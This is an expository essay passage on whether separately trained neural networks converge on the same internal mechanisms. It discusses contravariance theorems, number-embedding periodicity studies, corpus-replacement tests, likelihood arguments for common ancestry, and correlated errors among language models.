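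The second main theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer compared. If the earlier layers are minimal, strong alignment follows at each of them in turn, back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The exceptions form a set of weight settings with zero volume, so weights drawn uniformly at random would almost never fall into it.

For a ReLU layer to be "minimal" in this sense, the next layer must use every unit, every unit's input sum must cross zero, and no two units may be multiples of each other. No group of units may cancel down to a linear function, as ReLU(g) − ReLU(−g) = g does, and each unit must have some stretch of kink that it shares with no other unit. This definition excludes networks with idle or duplicated parts, but it does not require the smallest possible network or the shortest possible program.

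Hardness matters less in the second theorem than the contravariance principle suggests. The theorem assumes that two networks agree in their outputs and shows that they must also agree in earlier layers. Two networks can have equally low loss but different outputs, because they may make different errors. Their outputs would have to agree if both networks were nearly perfect at a task with one best answer. Predicting text is arguably such a task, since each possible next token has some true probability. Today's language models still make errors, so the theorem applies to them at best approximately.

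Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate agreement. If e_s is the mismatch at the last layer s and is small enough, the share of units in an earlier layer r that match with accuracy θ or better is at least

1 − e_s² · ∏L_ℓ² / ((1 − θ)² d_r)

Each L_ℓ limits how much a mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it, and the product runs over the layers from r to s − 1. If every L were 2, going back ten layers would multiply the error term by about a million, and the bound would be uninformative unless the mismatch at the end was tiny. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for real architectures, so it is unclear whether the result constrains a deep network at all.

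The theory extends to transformers. The units inside attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) can match one to one, but the theory implies only weak alignment in the residual stream, the running total to which each part adds its output.

### Many tasks, large models and simple solutions

The contravariance theorems compare networks that solve the same task. Huh and colleagues go further and claim that networks trained for different purposes, even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of the world. They call this model the Platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Images and texts correspond to the shadows. They offer three arguments for this convergence.

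One argument from Huh and colleagues extends the contravariance principle from harder tasks to more tasks. Fewer representations work well for twenty tasks than for ten of them, and a general-purpose model has to handle many. Huh and colleagues accept that this applies only to systems trained on many tasks. A model that predicts protein structure and a model that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may do well with shortcuts that have little to do with the wider world.

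Greater capacity may also lead models to the same mechanism. Suppose one representation is best for a given objective. Small models may be unable to express it, and each may settle on a different approximation. Larger models can get closer to the best representation, and therefore to each other. This requires enough data, a good optimiser, and objectives with roughly the same optimum.

Extra capacity could also work against convergence, because a larger model has more ways to fit the same data. Huh and colleagues raise this problem and answer that deep networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to find simple fits. Some of this bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, but networks show it even without them. Huh and colleagues hypothesise that the bias grows with model size. The capacity argument depends on this hypothesis, because otherwise larger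 models could just as easily become more different from one another.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" works out mathematically what models might converge to, using contrastive learners trained to tell whether two observations occurred close together. For observations a and b, the ideal score is, up to a constant, log[P(a | b)/P(a)], where the ratio is how many times more often a occurs near b than it does in general. If "kettle" appears in 1% of all passages but in 10% of those that mention steam, the ratio is 10. Suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and one text, and that each image and each text corresponds to exactly one event. Then the frequencies are the same in both kinds of data, and a learner trained on images ends up with the same similarities as a learner trained on texts.

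Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of an exact correspondence is false. Text cannot fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and an image cannot easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models to converge only to the extent that text and images carry the same information. The alignment they measured between language and vision models rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether this is a strong result.

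Their hypothesis is also about representations, which they compare by the similarities each model assigns to pairs of inputs. Two models can assign the same similarities even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other, because rotating a representation leaves the similarities unchanged. The models could also have computed their representations by different steps. So even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not imply that the models share a mechanism.

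A shortcut, such as looking for a quay to recognise a ferry, may be simpler than a fit that captures something about the world. Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* that shortcuts become inefficient as conditions change. They measure this inefficiency in code length, the number of bits needed to record the right answers given the model's predictions. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one eighth, for example, recording that answer takes three bits. In simplified form, suppose that learning to recognise a ferry's shape takes K more bits than learning to look for a quay, but looking for a quay adds c bits in every new setting where it fails. Recognising the shape then takes fewer bits overall once there are more than K/c such settings.

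Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that shared images, tasks and architecture might be enough to explain why networks resemble brains. To test this, they propose holding data and architecture fixed while varying the range of changes that a network meets in training. If their own account is right, this range should affect how closely networks resemble brains, even after allowing for accuracy on familiar data. If varied conditions supply the selection pressure, a new lineage trained on narrow data might rely on shortcuts and lack the mechanism that other models share.

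### Different networks that fit the same data

In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a widespread problem in machine learning that they called underspecification. One training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data but behave differently on other data, even when the models differ only in their random seed. This counts against the premise that a task has few solutions.

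Later work found differences inside the networks too. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) examined recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and feed their own state back in. The tasks came from neuroscience and included reproducing a time interval and comparing two stimuli separated by a delay. Training networks with identical settings produced a handful of qualitatively different types of solution. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, although the relative independence of the units that produced the slow theta rhythm largely persisted across runs. These results fit weak universality better than strong universality.

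A defender of contravariance can reply that these tasks are small, and that the principle predicts many solutions to easy tasks. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained recurrent networks more similar, even as their weights became more different. But the reply is convincing only if researchers measure hardness independently of how similar the networks are. Otherwise they can explain any difference by calling the task easy. m_ℓ(ε) could be such a measure, but researchers still need to estimate it for large models.

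Even if a hard task leaves few solutions, they may still be very different from one another. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on the control of movement, raises this objection to the contravariance principle, arguing that a few very different solutions provide more variety than many nearly identical ones. The objection applies to the informal version of the principle, which infers that solutions are similar because there are few of them. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems avoid it by proving that the units themselves match, but the proofs assume minimality and agreement at the last layer.

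It is also uncertain how much of the narrowing comes from the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks on standard neuroscience tasks one after another, and penalised each new network if the activity of earlier ones could predict its own. The later networks found solutions that ordinary training does not, storing information in patterns of activity that changed over time instead of in steady states. Some of these solutions did better than the standard ones in difficult conditions unlike those in training, so the solution ordinary training favours is not always the one that generalises best.

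Huh and colleagues could answer that simplicity bias explains why ordinary training never finds these alternatives. That is a reasonable defence of convergence, but it means the selection pressure comes partly from the optimiser, the architecture and how developers set the initial weights. A new lineage trained on the same task, but differing in these respects, might then settle on one of the alternatives.

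Real networks may also fail the minimality condition. The conventional models in the copy-paste experiment each had many induction heads, which looks like duplication. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer. They think m_ℓ/d_ℓ is often moderate or high, because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the added capacity is useful. This evidence is indirect, and they suggest testing the claim by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

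Exact duplicates are probably rare, since two trained units will seldom be multiples of each other. Units with very little influence are a more realistic problem. Such a unit can differ greatly between two networks while barely affecting their outputs, so the constants L_ℓ would be large and the approximate theorem would guarantee little. Yamins and Nayebi also leave open whether training moves weights towards the exceptional settings where the theorem fails. They see no reason to think it does, but gradient descent does not spread weights evenly over all possible values.

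Even two networks with the same mechanism may respond differently to further training. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) compared two recurrent networks with identical outputs and identical internal activity. Their weights differed only in ways that did not affect the loss, so training had put no direct pressure on these differences. When both networks then trained on a new task, the differences led to different weight updates, and the networks began to give different outputs for the same input. Two lineages could therefore develop the same mechanism under common selection pressure, and the same fine-tuning could preserve it in one and change it in the other.

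## Shared training data as inheritance or as common environment

Training data is both a condition of training and a source of content for models. If two developers train on the same web crawl and their models share a mechanism, both models may have inherited it from the crawl. The crawl may instead have been a common environment, in which each model separately developed the mechanism to solve a problem that other text would also have posed.

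Suppose two pupils at different schools use the same history textbook. Both give the wrong year for a battle because of a misprint, and both can explain why the war began. With another textbook, they would not have made the same mistake, but they would probably still have learned why the war began.

Models from different developers share large amounts of training data. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and that three of them also trained on Wikipedia and books. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that models of this size cannot have completely independent training data. "Independently trained" usually means only that the models differ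 in architecture, training procedure and data selection.

A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's attention heads. A web crawl is not an ancestor in this sense, because it contains patterns, and training builds the mechanisms that exploit them. Text written by earlier models can also carry properties of those models, but this is a separate channel. The inheritance reading is therefore most plausible when the pattern is peculiar to one collection, like the misprint.

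The two readings lead to different predictions. If a mechanism comes from something peculiar to Common Crawl, a new system should have it only if its developers use Common Crawl or pages copied from it. If it comes from a problem that most text poses, it should also appear in a system trained on licensed books or transcribed speech. As long as every developer uses the same crawl, the predictions are the same, so comparing today's models does little to show which reading is right.

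### Replacing the corpus

One way to separate the readings is to train several models with the same recipe on each of two corpora, D and D′, that pose the same task but share no documents. If models trained on D′ are about as likely to acquire the mechanism as models trained on D, the mechanism does not depend on the particular documents in D. If they are much less likely to acquire it, the models trained on D took it from something that D has and D′ lacks. Each corpus needs several models because a single run can acquire or miss a mechanism by chance.

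Deciding what counts as the same task is difficult. Any corpus can train a model to predict the next token, but a corpus of chess games would hardly produce a mechanism for English names. If D′ matches D in every statistical respect, the mechanism is bound to survive and the test is uninformative. If D′ differs in many respects, the mechanism's absence could have many causes. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which property of the corpus creates the pressure, then choose a D′ that has this property and a control corpus that lacks it. If the mechanism also appears in the control, they named the wrong property.

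The result can also depend on how finely one describes the mechanism. Suppose two models name the wrong capital for a country because both trained on the same mistaken web page. Training them on a new corpus would remove the mistake but probably not the procedure for looking up capitals.

### Three cases

Suppose two developers train the same architecture on the same crawl from different initialisations, and both models learn to close quotation marks. The models share no learned weights, so they did not inherit the mechanism that way. But they were trained on the same corpus, which could still count as either an inheritance or a common environment. Training on the same data also does not guarantee agreement. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the predictions of separately initialised models converge on frequent words and function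 words such as "the", while on other tokens the models may agree less at the end of training than at the start.

Now give the developers two sets of newspapers with no article in common. If both models arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January, no shared article can be responsible. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain the circle by how often words occur together. For two months i and j, they find that approximately

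P_ij = P_i · P_j · C(d_ij)

P_i is the frequency of word i, P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, and C depends only on d_ij, the time between the two months. Under this condition, a simple word-embedding model, which learns a list of values for each word from these pair frequencies, provably places the months on a closed loop. Large language models also represent the months in a loop, but the proof does not cover them.

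Karkada and colleagues then deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words vary with the season, such as "ski" and "beach", and the months' associations with these words are enough to restore the circle. Words without a season, such as the numbers from "one" to "seventeen", could not restore it. A second set of newspapers would contain similar seasonal associations, so the months should still form a circle after the replacement. Even newspapers from the southern hemisphere, which would mention skiing in July, should produce a circle of months.

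Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture step by step. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained two diffusion architectures on each of two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 photographs of faces. Starting from the same noise, the models produced similar faces. These were closer to one another than to the nearest training photographs, so the models had not simply memorised their data. Much of the similarity follows from the average image and the way pixels vary together, which are nearly the same in both sets. A linear formula that uses only these statistics produces similar faces.

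When Wang and colleagues divided the photographs so that the two sets had different averages or variances, the models agreed much less. Training on the same subject matter therefore does not ensure agreement if the relevant statistics differ. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), models trained on separate sets of 1,000 images or fewer diverged when removing faint noise, as one would expect if each had memorised its own images. With 10,000 images or more, they largely agreed. A small corpus can thus give a model peculiarities that a larger one would not. However, each study drew its sets from a single collection, so the models still shared any effects of its compilers' choices.

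In the remaining case, one developer trains only on English and the other only on Chinese. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-2 small with a Chinese model of the same architecture and size. Both models completed sentences like the earlier one in which John gives the drink to Mary. To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on an altered sentence and measured how the answer changed. Both models followed nearly the same steps. Some heads detected the repeated name, others suppressed attention to it, and others copied the remaining name into the answer. The main difference was in the heads that make a name less likely as the answer. GPT-2 had a type that the Chinese model lacked, and the Chinese model had another type, which earlier work had found in Pythia.

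This result is strong evidence against inheritance from a shared corpus, but the models had the same architecture. Earlier studies found that Pythia, which was also trained on English, uses a different circuit from GPT-2 for this task. Changing the language may therefore matter less for this mechanism than changing the model's design. But the studies used different methods, and Pythia's training data also differs from GPT-2's.

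A mechanism can also disappear because the task it performs does not arise in the new corpus. English marks the past tense on the verb ("walk", "walked") and Chinese does not. Zhang and colleagues found that a bilingual model used feed-forward blocks to mark the past tense in English but did not use them this way in Chinese. If a Chinese-only model lacks this mechanism, its absence is not evidence that English models inherited theirs from a single web crawl.

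Other findings on languages are mixed. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could align the representations of models trained on different languages, but describes shared structure in independently trained models as underexplored. In *Double Trouble* (2026), adding a second language to the training data moved English concepts within the model's representations more than changing the random seed did. The models were small, at 310 million weights, and each bilingual mixture had only one run.

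### Varying data and task separately

Li, Vu and colleagues measured how overlap in training data and overlap in tasks affect the similarity of two models. They mainly used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the patterns of similarity that two models assign to the same inputs and has a maximum of 1.

One experiment varied the proportion of training examples that two models shared from none to all, while keeping the amount of data, the task and the architecture the same. Similarity between the models rose with the proportion in image classifiers and small language models, but not always in a small image-generating model.

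An experiment on task overlap trained pairs of models on identical images, each combining a shape, a digit and a colour, and varied only the labels. In the pair with the least overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit, while in the pair with the most, both learned to name all three together. The models' representations were more similar when their labels overlapped more, so the same data can lead to different representations when the task differs. This complements the corpus-replacement test, which keeps the task and changes the data.

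But the tasks that overlapped more were also harder. The models that named only shapes or digits had 8 or 10 possible answers, and the models that named all three properties had 800. Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle would predict more agreement on the harder task, so the experiment does not separate the effect of overlap from that of difficulty.

Li, Vu and colleagues also calculated how much information the degree of overlap gives about the similarity of two models. This mutual information was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures come from different experiments, and the one for tasks alone rests on one architecture and one collection of simple images, so they do not show that tasks matter more than data. Mutual information also reflects how predictable the similarity is, not how much it changes.

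CKA scores also call for caution, because the architecture can produce a high score before any training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612. Li, Vu and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture. That architecture may explain part of the similarity at every level of overlap, but it cannot explain why similarity rose with overlap.

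### Periodic patterns in number representations

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the data, architecture, optimiser and tokeniser in turn to study how language models represent the integers from 0 to 999. Each of these integers is a single token in the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3. A model stores a list of values for each token, called its embedding, which is 1,024 values long in the researchers' own models.

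Take one position in the list and read off its value for 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 999. If the values rise and fall every ten numbers, so that 7, 17 and 27 have similar values, the sequence has a component with period 10. A Fourier transform measures the strength of the component at each period:

F_ν = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn)

Here e(n) is the embedding of n, N is 1,000, the sum runs over all n, and the frequency ν is 1/T for period T. The power at period T is ‖F_{1/T}‖², the squared length of the resulting vector. A Fourier spike is a peak in power relative to neighbouring frequencies.

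Fu and colleagues found Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models of other designs, and older word embeddings. They also counted how often each number occurs in the training text, and the Fourier transform of those counts had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours.

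This changes how much one can conclude from shared spikes. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings were the same in every model, but those for other word pieces were not. Part of this agreement may reflect how often people write each number. Štefánik and colleagues also had other evidence, since in most of their tests they could recover a number's value from the models' internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

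To find out what the embeddings contain, Fu and colleagues used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal values. Here it receives the embedding of n and has to predict n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, this is the last digit. The probe can only compute weighted sums, so it succeeds on numbers outside its own training set only if the embeddings already separate the groups. The researchers scored it with Cohen's kappa:

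κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Kappa is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. A kappa of 85% at period 10 means the probe names the last digit correctly about 87% of the time.

The models had about 300 million weights and were trained on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with one factor changed at a time. The transformer scored 85 at period 10. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, recurrent designs that update a running memory as they read, scored 78 and 77. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer.

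### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence and the separation of numbers by remainder geometric convergence. Their Theorem 1 explains how a model can have the first without the second. Let Φ_T be the total power at period T and its harmonics, which are the periods T/2, T/3 and so on:

Φ_T = Σ ‖F_{ℓ/T}‖², for ℓ from 1 to T − 1

The theorem has two parts:

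- If Φ_T = 0, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance, which is 1/T.
- For any T ≥ 2, any C > 0 and any ε > 0, there are embeddings with Φ_T > C for which no linear probe has an accuracy above 1/T + ε.

Power at period T is therefore necessary for the probe to succeed, but no amount of it is sufficient.

The proof of the first part uses the average embedding of each group of numbers with the same remainder. The spread of these averages equals Φ_T/N, so if Φ_T is zero, all the averages are equal. An example illustrates the second part, with each number n from 0 to 999 represented by the single value n. The numbers ending in 3 average 498 and those ending in 7 average 502, so Φ_10 is not zero. But the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 all along the line, and a linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches and assign one digit to each, so it can get at most 109 of the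 1,000 numbers right. Multiplying every value by a large constant makes Φ_10 as large as one likes without helping the probe.

This example has power at period 10 but no peak there. The theorem concerns the amount of power, so the evidence that an actual peak can be useless to a probe comes from the LSTM. Its embeddings varied so much and so unevenly within each group that the periodic signal was lost among the other differences. Making the network shallower did not help, but adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised its score from chance to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10.

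### Changing the text, the optimiser and the tokeniser

In other runs, Fu and colleagues replaced numbers in the training text, or left the text unchanged but limited how much of it the transformer could use at once. The spikes were nearly identical in all of these runs, but the probe scores differed.

| Change to the training data | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens visible to one another | 77.2 |
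| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 number tokens visible to one another | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Each number token isolated from all others | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random according to its overall frequency | about 0 |

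The last version preserved only how often each number occurs, which was enough to produce the spikes but did not help the probe. The other versions show that the model learns to separate numbers using a combination of the words near a number, other nearby numbers, and longer passages. None of these alone accounts for the full score.

The optimiser mattered less than the data, and its effect depended on the architecture. Replacing Muon with AdamW lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 72 and Gated DeltaNet's from 78 to 70, but raised Mamba-2's from 77 to 80.

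Fu and colleagues showed the tokeniser's role by training transformers from scratch on addition alone. With numbers of up to nine digits, the models developed sharp spikes and nearly perfect probe scores at periods 2, 5 and 10, regardless of optimiser. With numbers of up to three digits, the spikes differed between runs and the probe scores stayed near chance.

The difference comes from how the tokeniser divides long numbers. It splits 271,828 into 271 and 828. To add 141,759, the model must add 828 and 759 to get 1,587, then write 587 and carry 1. Each output token is (a + b + carry) mod 1,000. A model that computes remainders after division by 1,000 can benefit from grouping numbers by their last digit. In the three-digit task, no sum exceeded 999, so nothing carried over into another token. In a test with six-digit numbers, the spikes and the separation appeared when the tokeniser used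 three-digit chunks, but not when it encoded most six-digit numbers as single tokens.

Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. The probes succeeded at periods 2, 5 and 10 in base 10 and at periods 3, 5 and 15 in base 15, but stayed at chance in base 16. The researchers attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A number's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine its last decimal digit, so a network can split the problem into two smaller ones. Sixteen is a power of 2, so it does not split this way. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The base 16 result also limits the explanation based on carrying, because addition in base 16 involves carrying too.

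### Whether "convergent evolution" is the right label

Fu and colleagues call both the spikes and the separation of numbers by remainder convergent evolution, and compare them to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus. The study's project page, also titled *Convergent Evolution*, includes a cladogram, a branching diagram biologists use to show common ancestry. This one groups systems by the kind of convergence they exhibit. It contains no information about ancestry, so it illustrates the claim but cannot support it.

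For the spikes, the label is only partly right. The models that Fu and colleagues trained had no learned weights in common, so they acquired the spikes separately. But the number counts in the training text already contain the spikes. Training favours knowledge of how common each number is because it helps a model predict text, and the spikes come with that knowledge as a by-product. They would probably remain if other text replaced the crawl, because people favour round numbers in most kinds of writing. The spikes are therefore evidence of a common environment, but not of a useful solution that several systems found separately. The project page makes nearly the same point when it attributes spectral convergence to the statistics of the data rather than to learned structure.

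The label "common environment" better fits the separation of numbers by remainder. Three architectures learned this separation with either optimiser, and removing the relevant signals from the data eliminated it. An explanation by common selection pressure requires this contrast. The separation also reappeared when sums replaced web pages as the training data. However, the pressure depended on human conventions, since it came from decimal notation and a tokeniser that cuts long numbers into chunks.

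Fu and colleagues did not train on a second collection of ordinary text, which would have been the cleanest corpus-replacement test. They probed eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion weights, and all scored above 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10, but these models' training corpora probably overlap. The largest, DeepSeek-V3, also scored 84 at period 7, where the smaller ones were near chance, so scale or newer training methods can produce structure that the decimal system does not explain.

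A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their models on addition, and the one pretrained on the original text learned faster than the one pretrained on randomly drawn numbers. The information the probe detected may have helped, but the second model had also missed everything else that text can teach about numbers.

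If a new system's tokeniser split every number into single digits, it would have no token for 537, and so no embedding in which to look for the pattern. The pattern might still appear deeper in the network. When Fu and colleagues probed the middle layers of existing models on numbers up to 999,999, most of which span two tokens, the probes recovered the last digit almost perfectly.

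## Inferring ancestry from similarity

Fu and colleagues could trace the number patterns to particular conditions because they trained their own models and changed one condition at a time. Outsiders cannot do this with most released models, so a researcher who finds the same feature in two of them has to judge from the resemblance whether the models inherited it. Biologists cannot rerun evolution either, and their reasoning about ancestry also works for AI models, with some changes.

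### The law of likelihood

Under the law of likelihood, an observation O favours hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂ if O is more probable when H₁ is true than when H₂ is true. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, Pr(O | H₁) / Pr(O | H₂), where Pr(O | H) is the probability of O given H.

Suppose a street map shows an alley that does not exist, and a rival's map shows the same alley. If the rival copied the map, there is perhaps a 0.9 probability that the alley would appear on the copy. If the rival surveyed the town separately, the probability might be 0.0001, so the shared alley is 9,000 times as likely if the rival copied. Both maps also show the railway station, but any competent map would, so the station is no evidence of copying. The probability that the rival copied depends on this ratio and on other evidence, such as which map came out first.

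### Common and separate ancestry

Sober and Steel (2018), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, apply this law to two species, A and B, that share a trait. Under common ancestry, both descend from one ancestor. Under separate ancestry, they descend from two unrelated ancestors. Sober and Steel prove that the shared trait favours common ancestry if five assumptions hold:

- A species is equally likely to have the trait under either hypothesis.
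- Once we know whether an ancestor had the trait, events in A's line carry no information about events in B's line.
- None of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
- Under separate ancestry, whether one ancestor had the trait carries no information about whether the other did.
- If having the trait in the common ancestor makes A more likely to have it, it also makes B more likely to have it, and if it makes A less likely, it also makes B less likely.

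These assumptions allow the trait to be useful or useless, and the two lines to change at different speeds. If they fail, a resemblance can favour separate ancestry. Sober and Steel describe a trait with three forms, where an ancestor has the first or third form with probability 0.49 each and the second with probability 0.02. Selection turns the first form into the second in A's line but leaves the third alone, while in B's line it turns the third into the second but leaves the first alone. If A and B have a common ancestor, they will both have the second form almost only if that ancestor had it, so the probability is about 0.02. If they have separate ancestors, each ancestor could have had either the second form or the one that selection turns into it, so the probability is 0.51², or about 0.26.

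To calculate the strength of the evidence, Sober and Steel need a model of how traits change. In the simplest one, chance events occasionally strike a line and redraw its trait at random, and the overall frequency of each form stays constant. The likelihood ratio of common to separate ancestry is then

1 + ((1 − p)/p) · e^(−2rt)

Here p is the probability that any one species has the trait, r is the rate of change, and t is the time since the common ancestor. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that no such event has occurred in a given line since then, and squaring it covers both lines. Under common ancestry, A has the trait with probability p. If A has it, B is certain to have it when neither line has had an event, and otherwise has it with probability p. Under separate ancestry, both have the trait with probability p². The ratio is the probability that both have the trait under common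 ancestry divided by p².

If e^(−rt) = 0.8, then e^(−2rt) = 0.64. For a quirk with p = 0.05, the ratio is 1 + 19 × 0.64, or about 13. For a useful trait that 90% of species would have anyway, it is about 1.07, which is almost no evidence. If a third species equally distant from the ancestor shares the quirk, the ratio rises to at least 213. As t grows, the ratio falls towards 1, because over a long enough history species lose the similarities they inherited.

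### Darwin's principle

Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that adaptive characters are "almost valueless" to a systematist, someone who classifies organisms by descent. This is because p in the formula is high, whether or not the lines are related, if selection would produce the trait in any line that needed it. Sober's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* contrasts the torpedo shape of sharks and dolphins with the tailbone that humans share with monkeys. The torpedo shape helps any large swimming predator, so it is weak evidence of ancestry. The tailbone is useless to humans, which makes a separate origin improbable. Sober and Steel find that when selection pushes a trait in one direction, harmful similarities are the best evidence of common ancestry, neutral ones are the next best, and useful ones are the worst.

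The genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate DNA into proteins, is an exception. Nearly all organisms use the same code for the same purpose. Although the code is clearly useful, Francis Crick argued in 1968 that its universality was strong evidence for common ancestry, and biologists still agree. Sober and Steel suggest that stabilising selection explains why such a useful trait can be strong evidence. It works against departures from whatever a line already has, which lowers r. In the example above, halving r raises the ratio for the quirk from about 13 to 16. The effect is larger for a trait with many possible forms. With 100 equally probable forms, halving r can multiply the ratio by up to 5.5.

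A tokeniser's numbering of tokens is a similar case in AI. Every token needs a number, but almost any numbering would do, so two developers are very unlikely to choose the same one by chance. Renumbering the tokens of a trained model breaks it unless the weights change to match. A shared numbering is therefore excellent evidence that one model's recipe came from the other's, even though each model needs its numbering to work.

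Helgeson (2018), in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered*, objects to this way of arguing for ancestry. The theorem concerns exact matches, and when two species are only similar, the conclusion can depend on assumptions that nobody can check. Suppose a bone is 1 cm long in one species and 4 cm in the other. In Helgeson's calculation, this difference favours separate ancestry if the possible lengths run from 1 to 5 cm, and common ancestry if they run from 1 to 15 cm. The conclusion can also change with how long the two lines have had to diverge. Helgeson thinks that Darwin's remark about adaptive characters was about which species are most closely related, given that all the species compared share an ancestor. That question is easier because lengthening every branch of the tree in proportion does not change which tree the evidence favours.

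The harder question is unavoidable for AI models, because the weights of models trained from fresh random weights do have separate ancestry. Helgeson's objection about the range of possibilities applies fully to circuits. When two models' circuits share three of four components, there is no list of all possible circuits against which to judge the match. Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty because they list the possible answers.

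### Shared mistakes

Any capable model tends to give correct answers, so shared correct answers are weak evidence of common ancestry. Shared wrong answers should be better evidence, since a model can be wrong in several ways. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) used correlations among wrong answers to sort language models into a taxonomy. Shared errors can suggest that two models are related, but because errors are behaviour, they don't show that the models work alike internally.

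Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made a much larger comparison using data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, against 33% if the models had chosen among those options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, it was 42% against 13%.

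The researchers then estimated how agreement on errors varies with the features of a pair. The last row below sums the coefficients for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face (percentage points) | Helm (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

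Common descent predicts the effects of company and architecture, because one company's models often share weights, data and training recipe. But these effects are small compared with the gap between 33% and 60%, which also exists for models from different companies. Most of the agreement on Helm therefore has some other source.

On Helm, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both got wrong, which is unsurprising because the vision model builds on the earlier text model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,090, and they chose different wrong answers on about four of these. Even if 90% of the models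 that got each question wrong had chosen the same wrong option, two unrelated models would differ on at least 18% of their shared errors, which is more than 500 questions.

Chance and misleading questions cannot explain the similarity between these two models' answers. Some direct connection is far more likely, but it cannot be identified from the answers alone. One model may be a lightly modified copy of the other, both may come from a third, or the leaderboard may have recorded one system under two names.

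### Why more accurate models share more mistakes

Several studies have found that shared errors increase with accuracy among models from different companies. There is no obvious reason for this if shared errors come mainly from inheritance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten models that judge other models' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and it was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers.

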